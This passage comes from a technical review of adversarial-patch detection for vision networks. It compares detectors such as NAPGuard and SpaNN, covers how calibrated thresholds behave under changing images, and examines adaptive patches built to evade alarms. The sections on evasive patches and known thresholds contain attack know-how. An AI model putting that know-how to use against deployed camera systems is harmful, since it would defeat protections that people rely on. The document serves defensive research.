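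Zheng and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches are harder to detect because they are unlike the patches used in training. A common explanation is that they lack the fine, high-frequency detail that gives other patches away, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between the two kinds. Patches made by an attack called TC-EGA on YOLOv2 also support their argument. These patches don't look natural, but they do look unlike other patches, and they often got past NAPGuard. With NAPGuard running, YOLOv2's precision was 47.5% under this attack and 72.9% under T-SEA.

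The same exception shows how the network can matter even to a method that does not use it. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between patches from different attacks, with lower values for patches that look more alike. The distance between TC-EGA and AdvPatch patches was 68 when both came from Faster R-CNN, 77 from D-DETR and 142 from YOLOv2. The source network influences how a patch looks, so a defender who installs a new network may face patches that an image-based method has not been exposed to. The false-positive rate would stay the same, but the true-positive rate could fall.

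Training on more varied patches helps detectors. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third trained method on part of their own collection, precision rose by an average of 15.1 points. NAPGuard also improved on two clothing attacks kept out of the training set, from 52.2% to 73.2% on one and from 50.2% to 70.9% on the other. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, a much smaller collection, instead lowered those scores to 43.9% and 41.3%.

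Wang and colleagues report much better repair of naturalistic patches, but their figures are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's. In their tests, DM-NAP reduced the undefended networks' mAP to 22–29%, and APEX raised it to 74–81%. SAC reportedly raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 25.2% to 60.3% under the same attack, yet it correctly located only 6.3% of the DM-NAP patches. A rough mask can sometimes be enough, but in the benchmark SAC restored only 0.2 points against DM-NAP. The APEX figures are therefore weak evidence that image-based methods have solved the problem of naturalistic patches.

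### NAPGuard against SpaNN

Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared an image-based alarm with an activation-based one. The table gives the share of clean and patched images that each method identified correctly, first for effective patches and then for ineffective ones.

| Test | SpaNN | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch | 90.2% / 92.1% | 65.9% / 60.8% |
| Pascal VOC, one patch | 86.1% / 84.8% | 56.7% / 57.5% |
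| ImageNet, one patch | 96.7% / 96.4% | 69.8% / 69.0% |
| ImageNet, four patches | 97.3% / 97.7% | 88.7% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one patch | 98.8% / 98.5% | 75.9% / 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10, four patches | 99.8% / 99.8% | 93.4% / 93.3% |

Like SpaNN, NAPGuard did about equally well on effective and ineffective patches in most rows. But it was far less accurate than SpaNN, and this seems to contradict NAPGuard's strong results in the benchmark.

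The choice of patches explains much of this. The princess patch in the INRIA and Pascal VOC tests comes from DM-NAP, the attack that defeated NAPGuard in the benchmark, and is in GAP's hardest test group. That comparison is still fair, because SpaNN was not trained on that patch either. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, SpaNN had an advantage because it was trained on patches from the same attack used in the test, while NAPGuard was trained on patches meant to hide people.

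SpaNN also beat NAPGuard in most cases in the test with the "electric guitar" pattern, which removed that advantage because neither method had been trained on the pattern. NAPGuard's training patches also included the one used to train SpaNN. NAPGuard came close only with four patches on ImageNet. SpaNN also did better on both of GAP's harder groups, and only NAPGuard did noticeably worse on the hardest group than on the other. But those groups contain just 22 and 16 clean images, too few to compare false-positive rates.

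On this evidence, first-layer activations generalise better to unfamiliar patches than NAPGuard's training does. But the advantage depends on the method, since NAPGuard repaired far more damage in the benchmark than the activation-based Z-Mask did.

### A fixed reference network

AntiStyler's use of VGG19 suggests a way to keep the activation signal without recalibrating for every protected network. A defender could run SpaNN or HyperNeuron on one fixed reference network and keep the same threshold when the protected network changes. Zhong and colleagues' results make this plausible, because the first layer of each of their networks detected most patches made on the others. The defender would no longer learn whether the patch affected the protected network, and would have to run a second network.

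The extra running time can be modest. AntiStyler added about 50 milliseconds per image to Faster R-CNN's 43, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark and APEX took 7 to 9 seconds. Avoiding recalibration saves little work if the defender already has a good layer and enough clean images, because recalibrating an activation-based threshold then only requires running those images through the new network and sorting the scores. An image-based method or a fixed reference network saves much more when a new network would otherwise require choosing a new layer or retraining a classifier, since both need patched images.

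## Does a calibrated threshold hold when the attacker adapts or the images change?

Calibrating a threshold on clean images controls the false-positive rate, but only for new images of the same kind. It doesn't control the true-positive rate, which depends on the patches the attacker chooses. A change in the images can affect both rates, while an attacker can affect only the true-positive rate, because the false-positive rate is measured on images without patches.

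### Night, weather and a new camera

The conformal guarantee covers only images that are exchangeable with the calibration set, so it may fail at night, in bad weather or after a change of camera. Fog and dim light reduce contrast, which lowers the activations of edge-detecting filters. Sensor noise raises these activations by adding small differences all over the image. A new camera may sharpen edges or compress images more heavily, which can raise or lower the scores.

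Take network A from the earlier invented example, with its threshold of 3.16, and suppose that a change in the images multiplies every score by the same factor:

| Change in all scores | Clean images flagged | Patches caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% |
| 30% higher | 19% | over 99% |
| 30% lower | almost none | 49% |

As with a threshold borrowed from another network, missing half the patches is more dangerous than raising false alarms, because nobody notices the misses.

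Noise changes activations unevenly. It probably raises the weak background activations more than the strongest ones, which would change the curves that SpaNN examines. A uniform change wouldn't affect SpaNN, because its saliency thresholds are relative.

Calibrating on a mixture of conditions helps, but the false-positive rate can still differ between conditions. If 80% of the images are taken by day and the rest at night, a threshold with an overall false-positive rate of 1% may flag 0.1% of daytime images and 4.6% of night ones. A separate threshold for each condition avoids this, provided the defender has enough images of each.

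Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone, varying the light, distance and angle. The patches did less damage in brighter light, and the defences repaired more of it. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. These figures are for the repaired output, and the experiment didn't measure alarm rates.

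### Patches in noisy images

Kumar and Agarwal added Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain of low-light pictures) and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) to photographs containing the ImageNet-Patch patterns. The ranges in the table cover all three kinds of noise.

| Network | Attack success, patch only | Attack success, patch and noise | Accuracy, patch only | Accuracy, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
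| ResNet-18 (source) | 46.1% | 77–78% | 29.8% | 2–3% |
| VGG-16 | 11.7% | 39–40% | 46.5% | 3–7% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.9% | 31–32% | 47.4% | 9–15% |
| XceptionNet | 8.3% | 15–17% | 38.9% | 9–14% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 28–30% | 60.9% | 12–20% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 4.5% | 24–31% | 51.6% | 5–7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.7% | 4–6% | 82.7% | 63–68% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 0.7% | 9–11% | 83.7% | 64–67% |

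Noise could account for much of the accuracy loss, but Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy with noise alone, so the figures are hard to interpret. They also don't report noise-only results for five object detectors, which lost 3 to 4 points of mAP to the patches and a further 13 to 18 when noise was added.

Attack success is better evidence, because it seems almost certain to count only the attacker's chosen class, which noise alone should seldom produce. With noise, average success on the five convolutional networks not used to make the patches rose from 8.5% to between 28% and 29%, and the transfer rate rose from 0.2 to about 0.45. Noise may weaken the evidence for the correct class, so that the patch has less to overcome. This would fit the earlier finding that, without noise, the attacker's class was often among GoogLeNet's top five but seldom first. A patch that fails on a clean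 image may therefore succeed on a noisy one, which is a good reason to flag ineffective patches too.

Noise reduced the patch detectors' accuracy less than the networks'. Kumar and Agarwal trained the detectors without noise, then added it to both the clean and the patched test images. With VGG16's features and patterns from the training set, the linear classifier's average accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet, though for one pattern it fell from 97% to 83% on ImageNet. With ViT's features and unseen patterns, average accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points, to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet.

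A small fall in accuracy can still mean many false alarms. With equal numbers of clean and patched images, the false-positive rate and the share of missed patches add up to twice the error rate. With VGG16's features, that sum rose from 4.4 to 8.2 percentage points on COCO, and on ImageNet from 4.2 to 10.2. Kumar and Agarwal report only accuracy, so the increase could have come from false alarms, missed patches or both. If it all came from false alarms, a camera taking 10,000 ordinary pictures a day would raise 380 to 600 more of them.

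Training a ViT-based patch detector with random noise didn't stop its score from dropping when the researchers added unseen kinds of noise. It scored 85.3% on unseen patterns and 79.8% with the added noise, compared with 85% and 80% for the version trained without noise.

### Monitoring the alarm rate and recalibrating

A defender can't measure the true-positive rate once the detector is in use, because nobody knows which unflagged images contain patches. Alarms are easy to count, though repeated alarms from the same object should count as one. If a camera normally raises 100 alarms from 10,000 independent images a day, the count should stay between 70 and 130 nearly every day.

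Counting alarms works poorly at low target rates. At 0.01%, the same camera raises one false alarm a day on average and none on 37% of days, so the defender learns almost nothing from a day without alarms. The full set of scores is more informative. Half of new clean images should score above the median of the calibration set. In the example where all scores fell by 30%, only 4% would, which the defender could see within the first hundred images. Checking the median can miss a change that affects only the highest scores, such as a new awning across the street, so both checks are useful.

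Changes such as a new camera, a new exposure setting or a move to another site call for recalibration before the system goes back into use. Otherwise, recalibration is needed when the alarm count or the median stays outside its normal range. Someone should look at the flagged images before recalibrating, because a rise in alarms may also come from an attacker testing patches.

Patches in the new calibration set would raise the threshold. Suppose the defender collects 500 recent images to set a threshold with a 1% target false-positive rate. Ten of the images contain patches, and all ten score higher than every clean image. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the 496th smallest score, which is the sixth lowest of the ten patched scores. A new patch of the same kind exceeds that threshold with probability 5/11, so the detector catches about 45% of them.

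Discarding every flagged image before recalibrating makes the new threshold too strict. If the old threshold flagged 1% of clean images and the defender leaves them all out, a new threshold set to flag 1% of the remaining clean images will flag about 2% of all clean images. The defender should remove only the images that contain patches.

Recalibration restores the false-positive rate, but it can't separate clean and patched scores that have moved closer together. If noise raises clean scores more than patched ones, the corrected threshold will miss more patches than the old one did before the change. The defender can measure the increase by pasting test patches into the new images.

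### Patches designed to avoid the alarm

An adaptive attacker wants a patch that fools the network and keeps the anomaly score low. Several research groups have attacked their own patch detectors this way, and most report that the two aims conflict.

Co and colleagues describe a trade-off between detectability and universality, the ability to fool the network on many images. They attacked HyperNeuron with full knowledge of the method, and the attack achieved on average 53% of the success that ordinary noise had on an undefended network. HyperNeuron had stopped most non-adaptive noise attacks, so adapting helped the attacker a great deal. But the evasive noise was much less effective than ordinary noise on the undefended network, which supports the trade-off. They used faint noise over the whole image and didn't repeat the test with patches.

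Rossolini and colleagues are less optimistic about scores from a single layer, such as those of HyperNeuron and FPDA. They write that their earlier work showed this approach to be ineffective against attackers who know about it. Z-Mask combines several layers partly for this reason. They tested it with attacks on its mask and attacks on its alarm. On the segmentation network DDRNet, the patches that Z-Mask failed to detect were not effective. No adaptive patch damaged the defended network more than ordinary patches had.

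These attacks could have been stronger. To save time, the researchers optimised the adaptive patches for 50 passes over the training images, compared with 150 for the ordinary patches in the main tests. They also tried only eleven weightings of the attacker's two aims, and a weighting between two of those might work better.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN with five adaptive patches at each of seven balances, using YOLOv2 and INRIA photographs. As they gave more weight to evasion, the patches' effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's true-positive rate. They conclude that SpaNN is robust to such an attacker. However, they plot the two rates separately, while the attacker cares about how often a patch is effective *and* raises no alarm. If $E$ is the share of images on which the patch is effective and $D$ is the true-positive rate, this joint rate $J$ can lie anywhere in the range

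$$\max(0,\; E - D) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(E,\; 1 - D)$$

With $E$ at 50% and $D$ at 70%, for example, the attacker might succeed unnoticed on 30% of images or on none.

Deng and colleagues did measure the joint rate, and their results show that the trade-off can be weak. Their patches covered 40% of small images, which were house numbers from SVHN and photographs from CIFAR-10. Two of the three comparisons below use a capsule network, which groups neurons into small units. The adaptive patch in each pair is the one with the highest joint rate.

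| Images and network | Patch | Detected | Fooled the network | Fooled it without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, capsule network | Ordinary | 83.5% | 14.7% | 2.3% |
| | Adaptive | 17.5% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, capsule network | Ordinary | 55.4% | 56.5% | 27.1% |
| | Adaptive | 18.8% | 56.8% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Ordinary | 30.9% | 30.7% | 23.5% |
| | Adaptive | 24.4% | 44.9% | 35.6% |

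On the CIFAR-10 capsule network, making the patch evade detection did not reduce its fooling rate. The rate dropped, to 5.8%, only when Deng and colleagues gave ten times more weight to evasion. On the convolutional network, the adaptive patch fooled more images than the ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary patch was not the strongest available. Deng and colleagues correctly conclude that the patch detector keeps some of its effectiveness, but on SVHN its true-positive rate fell from 83.5% to 17.5% at the same threshold, with the false-positive rate still at 5%.

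How hard a detector is to evade probably depends on what its score measures. Reconstruction error, which Deng and colleagues used, may have little to do with how a patch fools a network, whereas over-activation seems more closely tied to it. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument after running adaptive attacks on nine defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while Z-Mask, Jedi and PAD held up relatively well. They argue that suppressing the over-activation that Z-Mask measures, or the entropy that Jedi measures, also makes the patch less able to fool the network. They attribute PAD's robustness to its large, complicated segmentation network, which makes an evasive patch hard to optimise, but a better optimisation method might still find one.

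### A threshold the attacker knows

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can keep a patched image's score just below it. On network A, where the threshold is 3.16, the attacker has to lower a score of 4.5 by a little over 1.3 points. An attacker who knows only that the threshold lies between 2.5 and 3.5 has to lower it by more than 2 points to be sure of avoiding the alarm. Where lowering the score makes the patch less able to fool the network, the larger reduction weakens the attack further.

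Keeping the threshold secret gives limited protection, because an attacker with a copy of the network and similar photographs can follow the same calibration procedure and get nearly the same value. An attacker who has only a different source network can't do this directly. None of these experiments tested an evasive patch made on one network against another network with its own calibrated threshold, so we don't know how well evasion transfers. First-layer scores may be the most vulnerable to transferred evasion, because early layers tend to be similar across networks.

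It is a separate weakness if the attacker knows the saliency threshold. SpaNN reduces this weakness by using 20 thresholds, so the attacker has to imitate a clean image at all of them. But an attacker with a copy of SpaNN can still target its final score, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues did in their own test.

### Evasion can carry over to other patch detectors

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested their adaptive patches on other methods. They had optimised the patches only against SpaNN, but the true-positive rates of Jedi, Themis and ObjectSeeker fell too. The rates for Jedi and Themis fell well below those reported in their original papers for attackers who knew about the defences. NAPGuard's rate was unaffected at most settings, but it dropped sharply, and further than SpaNN's, when evasion had 95% of the weight.

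Much of this happened because the evasive patches fooled the network less often. ObjectSeeker, Jedi and Themis all depend on masking to change the network's output, and masking these patches changed it less. ObjectSeeker is the clearest case, because it masks the image along fixed lines regardless of what the patch looks like. This also explains how Jedi could hold up in Zheng and colleagues' test and do badly here. They measured how well the network found people after the defence, and a patch that evades Jedi without fooling the network doesn't lower that score.

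NAPGuard doesn't use the network's output, so its fall needs another explanation. Patches optimized almost entirely to evade SpaNN may also have lost the fine detail that NAPGuard relies on. If so, both methods depend partly on the same trace, even though SpaNN examines activations and NAPGuard examines pixels.

A defender therefore can't assume that two patch detectors will fail independently. If each misses 10% of patches, the pair would miss 1% if the misses were independent, but up to 10% if they coincided. The pair would also raise every false alarm that either detector raises. SpaNN and NAPGuard looked like a useful pair at most settings, but an attacker who knew about them could optimise a patch against both.

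### The record of earlier detection methods

Claims of robustness deserve caution because similar claims have failed before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven recent papers and broke all of them. Properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out not to be. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists their resulting advice, which includes using strong attacks, testing on more than handwritten digits, and reporting both false-positive and true-positive rates.

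Those methods dealt with faint noise. Deng and colleagues suggested that detection might work better against patches, since people can spot a patch easily. That is plausible, but over-activation could still be another property that attackers learn to avoid.

Tramèr (2021) also gives a theoretical reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proving that a method which reliably detects attacks up to a distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detection method accepts the altered image, the new classifier uses its label. If the method rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image that the method accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because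 the original photograph is within that distance. Any image it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but nobody knows how to make classifiers this robust even with unlimited computing time.

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detection methods. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One method's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced the best known classifier to 30%. Most of the 14 papers included no tests against adaptive attacks, and Tramèr considers this a main reason for the inflated claims.

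The proof doesn't directly cover patches. It requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so that two changes made in turn are never larger than the sum of their sizes. Patch size, measured as an area of adjoining pixels, doesn't satisfy it, because adding a patch in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right produces two separate patches rather than one patch of twice the size.

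The argument does work if distance means the number of fixed-size patches needed to turn one image into another. A method that withstands any two patches then yields a classifier that withstands any single patch. SpaNN was correct on 96.6% of ImageNet photographs in its two-patch test. If that held for every possible pair of patches, it would imply a classifier that resists any single patch on about 93% of the photographs ResNet-50 normally gets right. The test doesn't show this, because its patches were not designed to evade SpaNN.

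Certified defences offer a guarantee against adaptive attackers, but only within stated limits on the number and size of patches. They don't necessarily perform better in ordinary tests. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with a single patch per scene, average precision was 69.2% with the certified ObjectSeeker and 86.6% with PAD, which has no such guarantee. ObjectSeeker lost only 0.3 points when they added a second patch, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.
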